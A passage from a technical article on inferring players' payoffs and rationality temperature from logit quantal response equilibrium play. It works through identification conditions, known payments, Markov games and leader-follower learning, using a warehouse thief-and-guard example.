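| θ has length 1 | 0.895 | 0.446 | 0.107 |
| The best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.120 |
| θ₂ = 1 | 2.01 | 1 | 0.240 |
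| τ = 1 | 8.36 | 4.16 | 1 |

In every row, θ₁ is 2.01 times θ₂ and θ/τ equals the same β. The play determines these ratios, and the normalisation sets the common scale of θ and τ.

The ratios are enough for some purposes. For example, an observer needs only β to predict how the same players would behave in a new game with the same features, provided that their temperature stays the same. The observer also needs the scale to determine how large a fine would deter the thief, or whether one pair of players is more careful than another.

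Virk and colleagues say that recovering both scales requires assuming that the length of θ is known. Some normalisation is necessary, but it need not be this one. An observer who doesn't know any of the weights in θ will rarely have reliable information about the sum of their squares. Setting the length to 1 as a convention is harmless, but the resulting τ then depends on that convention.

The length also depends on the units the observer uses for the features. In the warehouse game at τ = 1, the observer recovers β = (1, −1) for crates and catches from play. Setting the length of θ to 1 gives a temperature of 0.707. If the observer counts crates by the dozen, the weight per dozen is 12 times the weight per crate, so β = (12, −1), and the same convention gives a temperature of 0.083. The players now look more than eight times as careful, although their play and preferences have not changed.

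A related problem arises when comparing groups. Suppose two pairs of players have the same temperature, but the second pair's payoffs are twice as large. Its β is then twice as long, so fixing the length of θ attributes the whole difference to temperature and makes the second pair seem twice as careful. Fixing τ = 1 instead attributes any difference in the length of β to the size of the payoffs. Ling and colleagues fixed τ = 1 throughout their 2018 work, so the payoffs they inferred are values of β.

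If the players are artificial and their designer's setting for τ is on record, the observer can use that instead of a convention.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) studies single decision-makers and fixes the scale differently. It proves the same scale ambiguity for choices between gambles, then removes it by assigning the value 0 to one end of the range of outcomes and 1 to the other. The temperature becomes a fraction of the full range of payoffs. In the warehouse game, payoffs run from −1 to 3, so a temperature of 1 becomes 0.25, whether the observer counts crates singly or by the dozen. This convention makes estimates from different games easier to compare, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone.

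Knowing one payoff is a stronger kind of information. If the observer knows that outcome (a,b) is worth c, then φ(a,b)·θ = c, and since θ = τβ,

τ = c / (φ(a,b)·β).

This works only if c is not zero, because a payoff of zero stays zero at every scale. If the payoff table is unrestricted rather than built from features, knowing a single payoff is not enough, because adding a constant to the whole table does not change play. The observer must instead know a payoff difference that play already identifies up to scale.

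A known payoff can also be inconsistent with the observed play. If someone told the observer that θ₂ = −1 in the example, the formula would give a negative temperature, and the observer would have to reject either the information or the model. A known length never gives a negative temperature, because a length is positive.

Partial knowledge of θ narrows the range of possible temperatures. If the observer knows only that θ₂ lies between 1 and 3, the temperature lies between 0.24 and 0.72. Liao and colleagues assume an upper bound on the length of θ, but they do so to keep the set of possible weights bounded when the rank condition fails. With τ unknown, such a bound would give the temperature an upper limit but no positive lower limit.

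### Adding a known payment

Substituting θ₂ = 1 into the two equations of the example gives

−0.3θ₁ + 0.7 = 0.405τ,

0.4θ₁ − 0.6 = 0.847τ.

These equations are still linear in θ₁ and τ, but they now contain the constant terms 0.7 and −0.6, which make the system inhomogeneous. Doubling a solution no longer gives another solution, because the constant terms do not double. The only solution is θ₁ = 2.01 and τ = 0.240.

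The same thing happens whenever the observer knows part of the payoff. Suppose that in addition to the unknown part φ(a,b)·θ, the column player pays the row player a known amount of money s(a,b). Let z list the average effect of the payments on each comparison between actions, calculated just as the entries of X are. The row player's entries are Σ_b ν(b)(s(a,b) − s(1,b)), and the column player's are Σ_a μ(a)(s(a,1) − s(a,b)). The equilibrium conditions become

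Xθ + z = τy, or Xθ − τy = −z.

The d + 1 unknowns are uniquely determined if and only if the matrix formed by adding y to X as an extra column has rank d + 1, which requires at least d + 1 equations. Without payments, the matrix cannot have that rank, because y = Xβ is a weighted sum of the columns of X. With payments, it requires X to have rank d and z not to be a weighted sum of the columns of X. The second condition means that no change in the feature weights can reproduce the payments' effect on the players' comparisons.

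In the example with two unknown prizes, X has two independent columns and only two rows, so any payment has the same effect as some change in the weights. The observer can avoid this problem by watching the players both before and after introducing a payment.

Suppose the true temperature τ is $0.50, so the prizes are worth $4.18 and $2.08. The observer finds β = (8.36, 4.16) from the original play but doesn't know how many dollars a unit of β represents. The observer then has the column player pay the row player an extra dollar whenever the outcome is row 2, column 2. In the new equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.449 instead of 0.4, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.410 instead of 0.3. Solving the new equations gives β = (8.36, 6.16). The extra dollar added 2.00 to the second entry, so a unit of β represents $0.50, which is τ.

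This calculation assumes that a dollar adds exactly one unit to the payoff. It adds less for a risk-averse player who already stands to win a lot in that outcome. The calculation also assumes that the payment leaves the temperature unchanged, which the observer can check. The payment does not affect the prize in row 1, column 1, so the β for that entry should stay at 8.36. If the temperature rose to 0.65, β would fall to 6.43, and the observer could use the ratio of the two values to work out how much the temperature had changed and correct for it.

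Multiplying all the payoffs by a known factor is much less useful. If the payoffs double and the temperature stays constant, β doubles whatever the temperature is, so the observer learns nothing about the temperature's value. Such an experiment does test whether the temperature stays constant when the payoffs change.

The logit model with a fixed temperature predicts that play will shift as payoffs grow, even if the Nash equilibrium stays the same. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this prediction on people in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, using two-by-two games with a single, mixed Nash equilibrium. They found little support for the predicted shifts. A version of the model that allowed players to differ from one another fitted significantly better.

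*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) offers a theory in which such shifts would not occur. Its players' precision depends on the stability of the process by which they adapt to one another. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by a constant divides the precision by that constant and leaves play unchanged. Other changes to the game can also alter the precision. In one of the paper's examples, a centipede game in which players choose when to end a round as the pot grows, raising a payoff parameter from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the precision from 0.30 to 0.23, which raises the temperature by about 30 per cent. If people behave like this, an observer who uses the temperature from one game to infer payoffs in another will get them wrong, so the check provided by an unchanged prize is essential.

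### Two players with different temperatures

So far both players have shared one temperature. Let the row player have temperature τ₁ and the column player τ₂, and split the system into the row player's equations, with matrix X₁ and log-ratios y₁, and the column player's, with X₂ and y₂:

X₁θ = τ₁y₁,

X₂θ = τ₂y₂.

Multiplying θ, τ₁ and τ₂ by the same number leaves both lines true, so play cannot reveal their common scale. The ratio of the temperatures is another matter. Write r for τ₂/τ₁ and, in this section, β for θ/τ₁. Dividing both lines by τ₁ gives

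X₁β = y₁,

X₂β − r y₂ = 0.

This is a linear system in the d + 1 unknowns β and r, with y₁ in the role that the known payment had before. It has a unique solution if and only if its matrix, with X₁ and X₂ stacked in the first d columns and zeros above −y₂ in the last, has rank d + 1. This requires at least d + 1 equations and non-uniform play by both players. If the column player plays uniformly, y₂ is zero and r drops out of the equations. If the row player plays uniformly, y₁ is zero and any multiple of a solution is also a solution.

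The two equations in the two-by-two example have three unknowns, so they don't determine r, the ratio of the column player's temperature to the row player's. If the observer also knows that the first prize is twice the second, the row player's equation becomes 0.1β₂ = 0.405, so β₂ = 4.05. The column player's equation becomes 0.2β₂ = 0.847r, so r ≈ 0.96, which means the column player's temperature is about 4 per cent lower than the row player's.

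Some such restriction on the payoffs is unavoidable. For any strategies that give every action some probability, and any two temperatures, the table

Q(a,b) = τ₁ log μ(a) − τ₂ log ν(b)

has exactly those strategies as its equilibrium. Against any opponent, the row player's payoff from action a is τ₁ log μ(a) plus a constant, so the logit response is μ, and the same goes for the column player and ν. An observer who allows every payoff table can therefore fit any ratio of temperatures to any play.

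Symmetry is one restriction that lets an observer determine the ratio uniquely. In the symmetric rock-paper-scissors game with unequal prizes that Ling and colleagues described in 2019, the observer can measure the ratio without knowing or estimating the prizes.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, any strategy earns zero on average against itself. Let v be the row player's expected payoff in equilibrium. The logit formula says that each action's expected payoff to the row player is τ₁ log μ(a) plus a constant. Average these payoffs using the probabilities in μ, which gives v, then using those in ν, which gives zero because ν is facing itself. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant:

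v = τ₁ Σ_a (μ(a) − ν(a)) log μ(a).

The same steps for the column player give v = τ₂ Σ_a (μ(a) − ν(a)) log ν(a). Dividing one equation by the other, when v is not zero, yields

τ₂/τ₁ = Σ_a (μ(a) − ν(a)) log μ(a) / Σ_a (μ(a) − ν(a)) log ν(a).

For example, let paper win 1 from rock, rock win 2 from scissors, and scissors win 3 from paper. Solving for the equilibrium with τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 4 gives:

| Player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
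|---|---|---|---|
| **Row (τ₁ = 1)** | 0.4545 | 0.1871 | 0.3584 |
| **Column (τ₂ = 4)** | 0.3917 | 0.2938 | 0.3145 |

The sum in the numerator is 0.084 and the sum in the denominator is 0.021, so the ratio is 4, as it should be. The more careful player wins about 0.084 per round. If the two strategies were identical, both sums would be zero and the formula would not apply. But identical strategies that are not uniform can only come from equal temperatures in a symmetric game.

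The inferred ratio of temperatures depends on the assumption that the game is zero-sum, which equates one unit of the row player's gain with one unit of the column player's loss. If the guard cares half as much as the thief does about each crate and about the thief being caught, an observer who treats the game as zero-sum will conclude that the guard's temperature is twice its true value. In a general-sum game, each player's payoffs and temperature have a separate scale, so the observer needs two normalisations and cannot recover the ratio of temperatures from play.

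Adding temperatures within one shared scale does not require more normalisations. In a nested logit model, similar options form groups, which may form larger groups, and each group has its own noise parameter, or scale. *Nested logit* (2026) shows that the analyst must fix exactly one of these scales, however many levels there are. The analyst can then infer the others from the choices, except for the scale of a group with only one member, which cancels out of the choice probabilities. Ling and colleagues' 2019 model uses such nesting to let a player's rationality vary from one stage of a game to the next.

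### When play is uniform

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins k if the coins match and loses k if they do not. If the column player shows heads half the time, heads and tails both earn the row player zero on average, so the row player's logit response is also to show heads half the time. The same is true of the column player. Since a zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium at each temperature, even odds are the equilibrium at every temperature.

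The observer learns nothing from this about the game's single unknown weight, k, or the temperature, because X is a column of zeros. The stakes could be tiny or huge, and the players could respond almost perfectly to payoffs or nearly ignore them. The sign of k is also unknown, so the row player may be trying to match the coins or to avoid matching them. Setting the length of θ to 1 still leaves both k = 1 and k = −1 possible, each with any temperature.

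Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, in which every win is worth the same, fails in the same way because players choose each action a third of the time. In general, uniform play is the equilibrium if and only if every row of the payoff table has the same average and every column has the same average. The warehouse game would meet this condition if the thief cared only about being caught. The thief and guard would then choose evenly among their actions, and their play would not show how much the thief disliked being caught.

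The problem can arise without the logit formula. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) analyses a game with three actions for each player, labelled 1, 2 and J, assuming only that players choose better actions more often. If the row player chose 1 more often than 2, the column player would favour 1 over 2. That would make 2 the better choice for the row player, which contradicts the assumption. The reverse case fails similarly, so the row player must choose 1 and 2 equally often. A further argument of the same kind shows that each must have probability one third, and every such noisy equilibrium of this game is uniform.

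Adding a known payment to a game can make its payoffs and temperature uniquely determined. For example, if the column player in matching pennies pays the row player a known extra amount when both show heads, the players no longer choose evenly. The two equilibrium equations then contain a known constant and have a unique solution for the payoff parameter k and the temperature τ.

The two-by-two example with prizes θ₁ and θ₂ falls between these extremes, since uniform play there reveals something about the payoffs. With every probability equal to one half, the row player's equation is −½θ₁ + ½θ₂ = 0, and the column player's is the same with the signs reversed. Both imply θ₁ = θ₂. The log-ratios are zero, so τ drops out, and equal prizes of any size, positive or negative, fit the play at any temperature.

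## When one game is not enough

In a game with ten actions on each side, one equilibrium gives 18 equations for 100 payoffs. The equations are always independent, so they leave 82 numbers free. One is a constant that an observer can add to every payoff. The other 81 describe how each player's incentives depend on what the other does, and an observer can learn nothing about them from a single equilibrium without restricting the payoffs.

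### A table without features

The previous section gave a table that fits any play in which every action has some probability. With one temperature for both players, it is

Q(a,b) = τ(log μ(a) − log ν(b)).

Each payoff is the sum of a row term and a column term, so each player plays the same way whatever the opponent does. Any observed play could therefore come from two players who have no reason to pay attention to each other.

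The same play could also come from players whose interests interact in any way. Take any table T and subtract from each entry its row's average under ν and its column's average under μ, then add the overall average μᵀTν. Every row of the resulting table W averages zero under ν, and every column averages zero under μ. Adding W to Q therefore leaves every action's expected payoff unchanged at the observed strategies, so μ and ν are still the equilibrium. But Q + W differs from T only by an amount for each row and one for each column, so the gain from switching rows depends on the opponent's column in the same way in both tables.

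In the two-by-two example with two prizes, the row player chose row 1 with probability 0.4 and the column player chose column 1 with probability 0.3. All three of these games produce that play (payoffs are in units of the temperature):

| Game | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two prizes** | 8.36 | 0 | 0 | 4.16 |
| **No interaction** | 0.29 | −0.56 | 0.69 | −0.15 |
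| **Reversed** | −4.97 | 1.69 | 4.20 | −1.66 |

In the first game, the row player wants to match the column player's choice. In the second, the row player's payoff is 0.41 higher from row 2 than from row 1, whatever the column player does. In the third, the row player wants to avoid matching the column player's choice.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) lists quantal response among the usual ways of dealing with the ambiguity of payoffs. But noisy play alone leaves most of that ambiguity unresolved. For players in Nash equilibrium, the paper instead estimates the entire set of payoffs compatible with their behaviour.

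The construction also shows that an observer cannot test the model on one zero-sum game without restricting the payoffs, because any play that uses every action fits some payoff table.

### When several sets of weights fit

Features restrict the table, but they may not restrict it enough. Suppose the observer of the warehouse game at τ = 1 suspects that the thief likes warehouse 1 because it is closer to home. The observer adds a third feature, equal to 1 whenever the thief enters warehouse 1. This puts a coefficient of −1 in the thief's equation and 0 in the guard's, since the guard's choice has no effect on the feature. There are now two equations for three weights, and the solutions are

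β = (1, −1, 0) + t(−0.078, 1, −0.360), for any number t.

The entries are the values the thief places on a crate, on being caught and on entering warehouse 1. Setting t = 0 gives the original thief. At t = 1 the weights are (0.92, 0, −0.36), so the thief doesn't mind being caught but finds warehouse 1 inconvenient. At t = −1 they are (1.08, −2, 0.36), so the thief hates being caught and likes the short walk. All three thieves enter warehouse 1 with probability 0.466.

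This is the simplest failure of the rank condition, in which X has rank d − 1 and its null space is a line. Let ξ be a vector of length 1 along that line, and let θ₀ be the shortest solution. If the observer knows τ, the identified set is

θ = θ₀ + tξ, with t² ≤ M − ‖θ₀‖².

Liao and colleagues cap the squared length of θ at M, which reduces the set from an infinite line to a segment. At rank d − 2 the set is a disc, and so on.

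The observer assumes this limit rather than inferring it from play, but it can still be informative. If the thief's weights have length at most 2, a crate is worth between 0.80 and 1.05, while being caught is worth between −1.68 and 1.58, so the observer can't tell whether being caught is good or bad for the thief.

If the observer knows the length of θ but not τ, the identified set is curved. Virk and colleagues describe it as the part of a sphere that satisfies the linear equations. In the rank d − 1 case, let β₀ be the shortest solution of Xβ = y, and suppose play is not uniform. Every solution is β₀ plus a multiple of ξ, and dividing it by its length gives

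θ = cos α · β₀/‖β₀‖ + sin α · ξ and τ = cos α/‖β₀‖, for −90° < α < 90°.

As α varies, θ traces half a circle. The temperature is highest in the middle, where it equals 1/‖β₀‖, and falls towards zero at the two ends. So play sets an upper limit on the temperature but doesn't determine it. For the thief with three features, the limit is 1.01, and the original weights, scaled to length 1, have a temperature of 0.71.

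### The shortest solution

An observer who wants a single answer can choose the shortest θ that fits. Liao and colleagues discuss this option and compute it with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. When the rows of X are independent, the formula is

θ₀ = τXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Multiplying θ₀ by X gives τy, so θ₀ is a solution. It is also a weighted sum of the rows of X, so it is perpendicular to the null space of X. Every other solution is θ₀ plus a nonzero vector from the null space, so it is longer by Pythagoras's theorem.

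Liao and colleagues recommend the shortest solution because it avoids large coefficients and makes the calculation more stable. But the players' behaviour gives no reason to prefer short weights. In the warehouse game the shortest solution is (0.93, −0.05, −0.34), which makes the thief almost indifferent to being caught, although the true weight on being caught is −1.

The choice also depends on the units of the features. Suppose warehouse 1 is ten minutes closer to home, and the observer measures the third feature in minutes saved. The shortest solution becomes (0.92, 0.07, −0.04), and the thief seems to slightly enjoy being caught. In a table without features, the rule removes almost all interaction between the players. The shortest table that fits the two-prize play is nearly the same as the "no interaction" game above.

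Liao and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimated shortest solution approaches the exact one if the rows of X are independent. Without that condition, a small error in the observed strategies can raise the rank of X, and the pseudoinverse then includes the reciprocal of a number close to zero. In this part of their paper, θ\* stands for the shortest solution rather than the players' true weights, as it does elsewhere, so the theorem does not show that the estimate approaches the true weights.

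### What the fitting weights agree on

When the observer knows τ, a weighted sum of the payoff weights, c·θ, has the same value throughout the identified set exactly when c is perpendicular to the null space of X, or equivalently, when c is a weighted sum of the rows of X. The rows describe what each player gains by switching actions against the observed opponent, so every θ in the identified set implies the same gains and the same behavior in this game. If τ is unknown, the same holds for β, and the observer learns the gains in units of τ.

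Weights that imply the same play in the original game can imply very different play when the game changes. Suppose the thief may now stay at home, for a payoff of zero, and the penalty for being caught becomes five times as large. In the new equilibrium, a thief with weights (1, −1, 0) would stay at home 71 per cent of the time, while a thief with weights (0.92, 0, −0.36), whom the higher penalty does not deter, would do so 22 per cent of the time.

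An observer can work out in advance which questions have a single answer. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) sorts combinations of payoffs by whether they are identified. In one example, the rank is 42 out of a possible 48, and only some of the combinations that depend on a rival's action are identified. The paper also points out that an observer who knows a player's payoffs except for an added constant can predict the player's best responses to given opponents but not the player's total welfare.

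### Watching more than one game

A second game with the same θ and τ can rule out weights that fit the first. Call the games A and B. Stacking their equations gives a taller system:

X_A θ = τ y_A,

X_B θ = τ y_B.

The weights are unique up to scale if no vector other than zero lies in the null spaces of both X_A and X_B.

Suppose that on the next night warehouse 1 holds one crate and warehouse 2 holds three, while warehouse 1 is still closer to home. The thief's true weights are (1, −1, 0), so distance doesn't matter, and play is the mirror image of the first night. The thief enters the fuller warehouse with probability 0.466 and the guard watches it with probability 0.689. The weights that fit the second night are

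β = (1, −1, 0) + s(−0.078, 1, 0.360), for any number s.

Only the sign of the last entry has changed. For β to fit both nights, the second entry requires s = t and the third requires s = −t, so s and t are both zero. Each game alone has rank 2, but together they have rank 3 and determine all three weights. A thief with weights (0.92, 0, −0.36) would have played the same way on the first night but would have entered the fuller warehouse 57 per cent of the time on the second.

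The two nights give four equations for three unknowns. The observer can use the spare equation to test the model, or can let the temperature differ between the nights, since in this example the four equations determine the three weights and the ratio of the two temperatures.

Observing more games can't separate the value of a crate from the value of its weight if all crates weigh the same in every game. Combining data from several games is also never enough by itself to remove the scale ambiguity between payoffs and rationality.

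Without features, the games must share an entire payoff table, and something else has to make play change, such as known payments between the players. It takes ten equilibria to determine a ten-by-ten table, even though six give more equations than unknowns. Each equilibrium gives 18 equations, and the table has 99 unknowns apart from the added constant.

The reason is that the two players' equations overlap. The row player's equations show what each change of row gains against the observed column strategies, and the column player's show what each change of column gains against the observed row strategies. With K equilibria, both sets determine the numbers

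(μ_k − μ_1)ᵀQ(ν_l − ν_1), for k and l from 2 to K,

so (K − 1)² equations are redundant. If the K strategies of each player are linearly independent, the number of independent equations is

K(m + n − 2) − (K − 1)².

For the ten-by-ten game, this is 35 with two equilibria, 83 with six and 99 with ten. In general, the observer needs min(m, n) equilibria.

The overlap lets the observer measure the temperature without knowing or restricting the payoffs. Suppose the players' strategies are μ and ν at first, and μ′ and ν′ after the column player starts making known payments S(a,b) to the row player. The observer can calculate (μ′ − μ)ᵀQ(ν′ − ν) from the row player's equations and again from the column player's. Setting the two results equal eliminates Q and leaves

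τ = (μ′ᵀSν − μᵀSν′) / D,

where D = Σ_a (μ′(a) − μ(a)) log(μ′(a)/μ(a)) + Σ_b (ν′(b) − ν(b)) log(ν′(b)/ν(b)).

In the earlier example, an extra dollar in row 2, column 2 raised the probability of row 1 from 0.4 to 0.449 and of column 1 from 0.3 to 0.410. The numerator is 0.0317 and D is 0.0633, so τ is $0.50, the true value. Unlike the original calculation, this one does not require knowing which payoffs are zero, but it does require that the game is zero-sum and that both players have the same temperature, before and after the payment.

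### Games that unfold over time

In a Markov game, the players meet repeatedly in changing circumstances, called states. Both choose an action, the row player receives a reward r(s,a,b) from the column player, and the game moves to a new state s′ with probabilities that depend on the current state s and the two actions. The players care about later rewards too, so the payoff that governs their choice is the long-run value

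Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ E[V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation, where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state to the row player and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on that value. In each state, the players use the QRE of the matrix game with payoffs Q(s,a,b).

Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues both infer rewards in two stages. They assume that Q is a weighted sum of known features, Q(s,a,b) = φ(s,a,b)·θ, and stack the equations X(s)θ = τy(s) from all the states to find θ. They then calculate the value of each state from Q and the observed strategies,

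V(s) = μᵀQν + τH(μ) − τH(ν),

and subtract γE[V(s′)] from Q to get the immediate reward. The second stage requires the transition probabilities, which an observer can estimate by counting how often each state follows another.

For example, suppose the thief and the guard play on two nights with τ = 1 and γ = 1, and a thief caught on the first night cannot come back. The second night is the ordinary warehouse game, which is worth 0.386 to the thief, so getting away on the first night is worth 0.386 more than the crates alone. An observer who treated the first night as a separate game would infer a weight of 1 on each crate and −1.386 on being caught. The real penalty is 1, and the other 0.386 is the lost opportunity to steal again.

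Entropy accounts for part of that value, since the thief's average payoff on the second night is only 0.315. Both papers include the entropy terms, which suits players who value being unpredictable. Players who just make mistakes would value the second night at 0.315. The two interpretations of the logit formula give the same choice probabilities in a single matrix game, but here they lead to different inferred rewards.

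Liao and colleagues study games with a fixed number of steps and separate weights for each step h. They state in a theorem that the reward at step h is unique if and only if the stacked matrix has rank d at that step and every later one. This condition is stronger than necessary, because the Bellman equation for step h involves only the long-run values at steps h and h + 1.

A more serious problem is that their other assumptions prevent the matrix from ever having rank d. They assume that the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are weighted sums of the features. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and every pair of actions. That sum cancels whenever the observer compares two actions, so X has a null vector. At best, play determines the long-run values at each step, and therefore the rewards, up to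 an added constant. In the two-night example, with crates and catches as the only features, the observer would infer first-night rewards that are all 0.386 too low, although the differences between them would be correct.

Virk and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming only that Q is linear in the features. Their games have no last step, and one vector θ applies throughout. They show that θ and τ are unique if the stacked matrix has rank d, play is non-uniform in at least one state, and the observer knows the length of θ. This length is harder to interpret than in a matrix game, because θ now describes long-run values instead of rewards. The inferred rewards have the same scale ambiguity, because they grow in proportion to θ and τ.

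The rank condition also restricts the choice of features. Adding an amount c(s) to every long-run value in state s does not affect play, but it changes the inferred rewards by c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. No combination of features may therefore depend on the state alone. As a result, the observer's choice of features, not the players' behaviour, determines how good one state is inferred to be compared with another.

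Both papers' basic methods also require the players to visit every state, since an observer can't see how they would act in a state they never reach. Liao and colleagues offer an alternative that assumes a formula linking strategies across states, so play in common states helps predict play in rare ones.

Outside zero-sum games, even a full record of every state may not be enough to identify the payoffs. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that single-agent methods can recover only an action's average reward over the opponent's choices. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* surveys work that resolves such ambiguities by comparing situations with different transition probabilities, discount factors or rival strategies.

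### Choosing one player's strategy

An observer who controls one of the players doesn't have to wait for circumstances to change. In the leader-follower games that Wu and colleagues study, the leader commits to a mixed strategy x over m actions. The follower sees x and gives a logit response ν over n actions. If F(i,j) is the follower's payoff when the leader plays i and the follower plays j, each commitment gives n − 1 equations:

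Σ_i x(i)(F(i,j) − F(i,1)) = τ log(ν(j)/ν(1)), for j = 2, …, n.

There are m(n − 1) unknown payoff differences. Wu and colleagues prove that m linearly independent leader strategies are enough to find them all, however many actions the follower has. The leader can play each action in turn with probability 1.

At τ = 1, a thief who knows that the guard is at warehouse 1 enters warehouse 2 with probability 0.881. The log odds are 2, which is the difference between the thief's two payoffs. If the thief knows that the guard is at warehouse 2, he enters warehouse 1 with probability 0.982, and the log odds and payoff difference are both 4. Observing the thief's play against these two guard strategies is therefore enough to recover both payoff differences.

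The leader still can't detect a bonus that depends only on the leader's own action, but doesn't need it to predict the follower's responses. Wu and colleagues also assume that the leader knows τ; without it, the leader can recover only F/τ.

A perfectly rational thief would reveal much less. The guard would see only which warehouse the thief prefers, and would have to try different mixed strategies to find where that preference switches. It switches when the guard watches warehouse 1 two thirds of the time. Finding this point to within 0.001 takes about ten trials if each one halves the remaining range. The guard could then infer that one payoff difference is twice the other, but not how large either is compared with any noise.

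Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of trials needed to find the leader's best strategy against a perfectly rational follower can grow exponentially with the size of the game. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) is about finding a method whose number of trials grows only polynomially when one player's number of actions is fixed.

In practice the leader sees single actions, not probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that the leader can then learn the payoff differences to within an average error of ε/λ, where λ = 1/τ, with a number of observations proportional to

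m log(mn/δ)/(ρε²).

Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower plays any action against the strategies the leader tries. A typical noisy follower has ρ of about 1/n. As the follower becomes more rational, ρ shrinks towards zero, and the leader has to wait longer to see the follower's worst actions.

Too much noise is also a problem, because the payoffs then hardly affect the choices. Consider a follower with two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, and a leader who knows τ and watches 1,000 choices. The leader's estimate of the difference is most accurate near τ = 0.42, where the follower makes the better choice about 92 per cent of the time and the standard error is about 0.05. At τ = 5 the standard error is about 0.32. At τ = 0.1 the follower makes the worse choice only once in about 22,000 times, so the leader will probably never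 see it.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated games with ten actions per player. Their method, PURE, uses only the leader's ten pure strategies, in each of which the leader plays one action for certain. It gave more accurate estimates than spreading the same number of observations over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different leader strategies. The error fell more slowly with added observations at low λ, and it varied more from game to game at high λ, especially when there were few observations.

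A variant called PURE-Exp is designed for followers who are close to perfectly rational. If the follower almost always gives the same response to one of the leader's strategies, the leader replaces that strategy with an equal mixture of it and a randomly chosen one. This is meant to bring the follower's payoffs closer together, so that the follower makes more mistakes. The change improved the estimates, but they still got worse as λ rose further. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) extends the same idea to Markov games, where the leader learns the follower's rewards from logit choices alone.

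## How much depends on the logit form

The log-ratios in y measure payoffs only because the logit model assumes Gumbel-distributed errors. If the errors have another distribution, a different function converts choice probabilities back into payoffs, so the same play implies different payoffs.

The best-known alternative is probit noise, in which the errors are normal. With two actions, the probability p of the better one is Φ(gap/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The gap is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p). In the logit model the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81τ, so we can state both gaps in standard deviations:

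| Probability of the better action | Gap under logit | Gap under probit |
|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **0.88** | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| **0.99** | 2.53 | 2.33 |
| **0.999** | 3.81 | 3.09 |

Logit and probit differ most when mistakes are very rare. If a player picks the better action 60 per cent of the time in one comparison and 99.9 per cent of the time in another, the inferred payoff gap in the second is 17 times that in the first under logit and 12 times under probit. For moderate probabilities, the choice of model hardly matters. In the two-prize example, where the players chose their favoured actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, probit noise gives prizes of 5.19 and 2.59 in units of σ. Their ratio is 2.01, the same as under logit.

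Switching from logit to probit changes y but not X, because X contains only features averaged over observed play. The rank condition is therefore the same for any error distribution the observer specifies.

With three or more actions, the logit form also assumes that the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on those two actions' payoffs, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the thief finds the two warehouses equally attractive and enters each half the time. Warehouse 1 then gets a back door, which makes no difference to the crates or the guard. The thief still enters warehouse 2 half the time and uses each door of warehouse 1 a quarter of the time. An observer who treats the doors as separate actions will infer that warehouse 2 is worth 0.69τ more than either door, because log 2 is 0.69. This inference is wrong because it assumes independent errors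 for two doors that are really the same action.

The assumption of Gumbel errors also fits poorly in data on people choosing alone. *Is the distribution of resolvable uncertainty Type I extreme value?* (2025) tests it in four applications and rejects it in all four.

### Errors that can explain anything

An observer who drops the logit form and assumes nothing about the errors can learn nothing about payoffs from play in a single game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008). They proved that in any finite game with known payoffs, any play that gives every action positive probability is a QRE for some error distributions with mean zero. This remains true if each player's errors must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution, but requiring both rules out some play.

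The construction is easiest to see with two actions. When the guard watches each warehouse half the time, warehouse 1 is worth 1 to the thief and warehouse 2 is worth 0. Suppose the thief nevertheless enters warehouse 2 nine times in ten. Independent errors can explain this if the thief perceives warehouse 1 correctly and the error on warehouse 2 is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This error averages zero, but it makes warehouse 2 look better nine times in ten.

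Identically distributed errors can explain it if the two errors are related as follows. The error on warehouse 1 is uniform between −10 and 10. The error on warehouse 2 is 2 higher nine times in ten, and 18 lower the rest of the time, when adding 2 would give a result above 10. The error on warehouse 2 is then also uniform between −10 and 10.

For longer lists of actions, Haile and colleagues make the independent errors so large that payoffs hardly matter. The player takes the first action on the list whose error is positive, or the last action if no earlier error is positive. Adjusting the chance that each error is positive can produce any choice probabilities. In a game, the observed strategies determine every action's expected payoff, so we can choose each player's errors separately. Each player then responds to the other's actual play with exactly the observed probabilities, which makes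 the play an equilibrium.

If every payoff table can explain any play, no play can rule out a payoff table. This is a stronger result than a failure of the rank condition, which leaves a limited set of weights. It also differs from the earlier finding that a payoff table with no interaction between the players can fit any play under logit noise, because that finding relied on the observer's freedom to choose the payoffs, while this one relies on the freedom to choose the errors.

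Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless the assumptions about errors rule out much of the possible play, but they do not conclude that QRE is wrong. With known payoffs and one temperature, the logit form usually rules out most of it. In a game where two players have three actions each, describing play takes four numbers, and varying the temperature traces only one or a few curves through the possibilities. But in one such game that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted in 1995, each player has one very poor action. Once that action's probability is close to zero, some temperature matches almost any division between the other two that favours the better one. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend computing the range of play that the model allows in each game before judging its fit.

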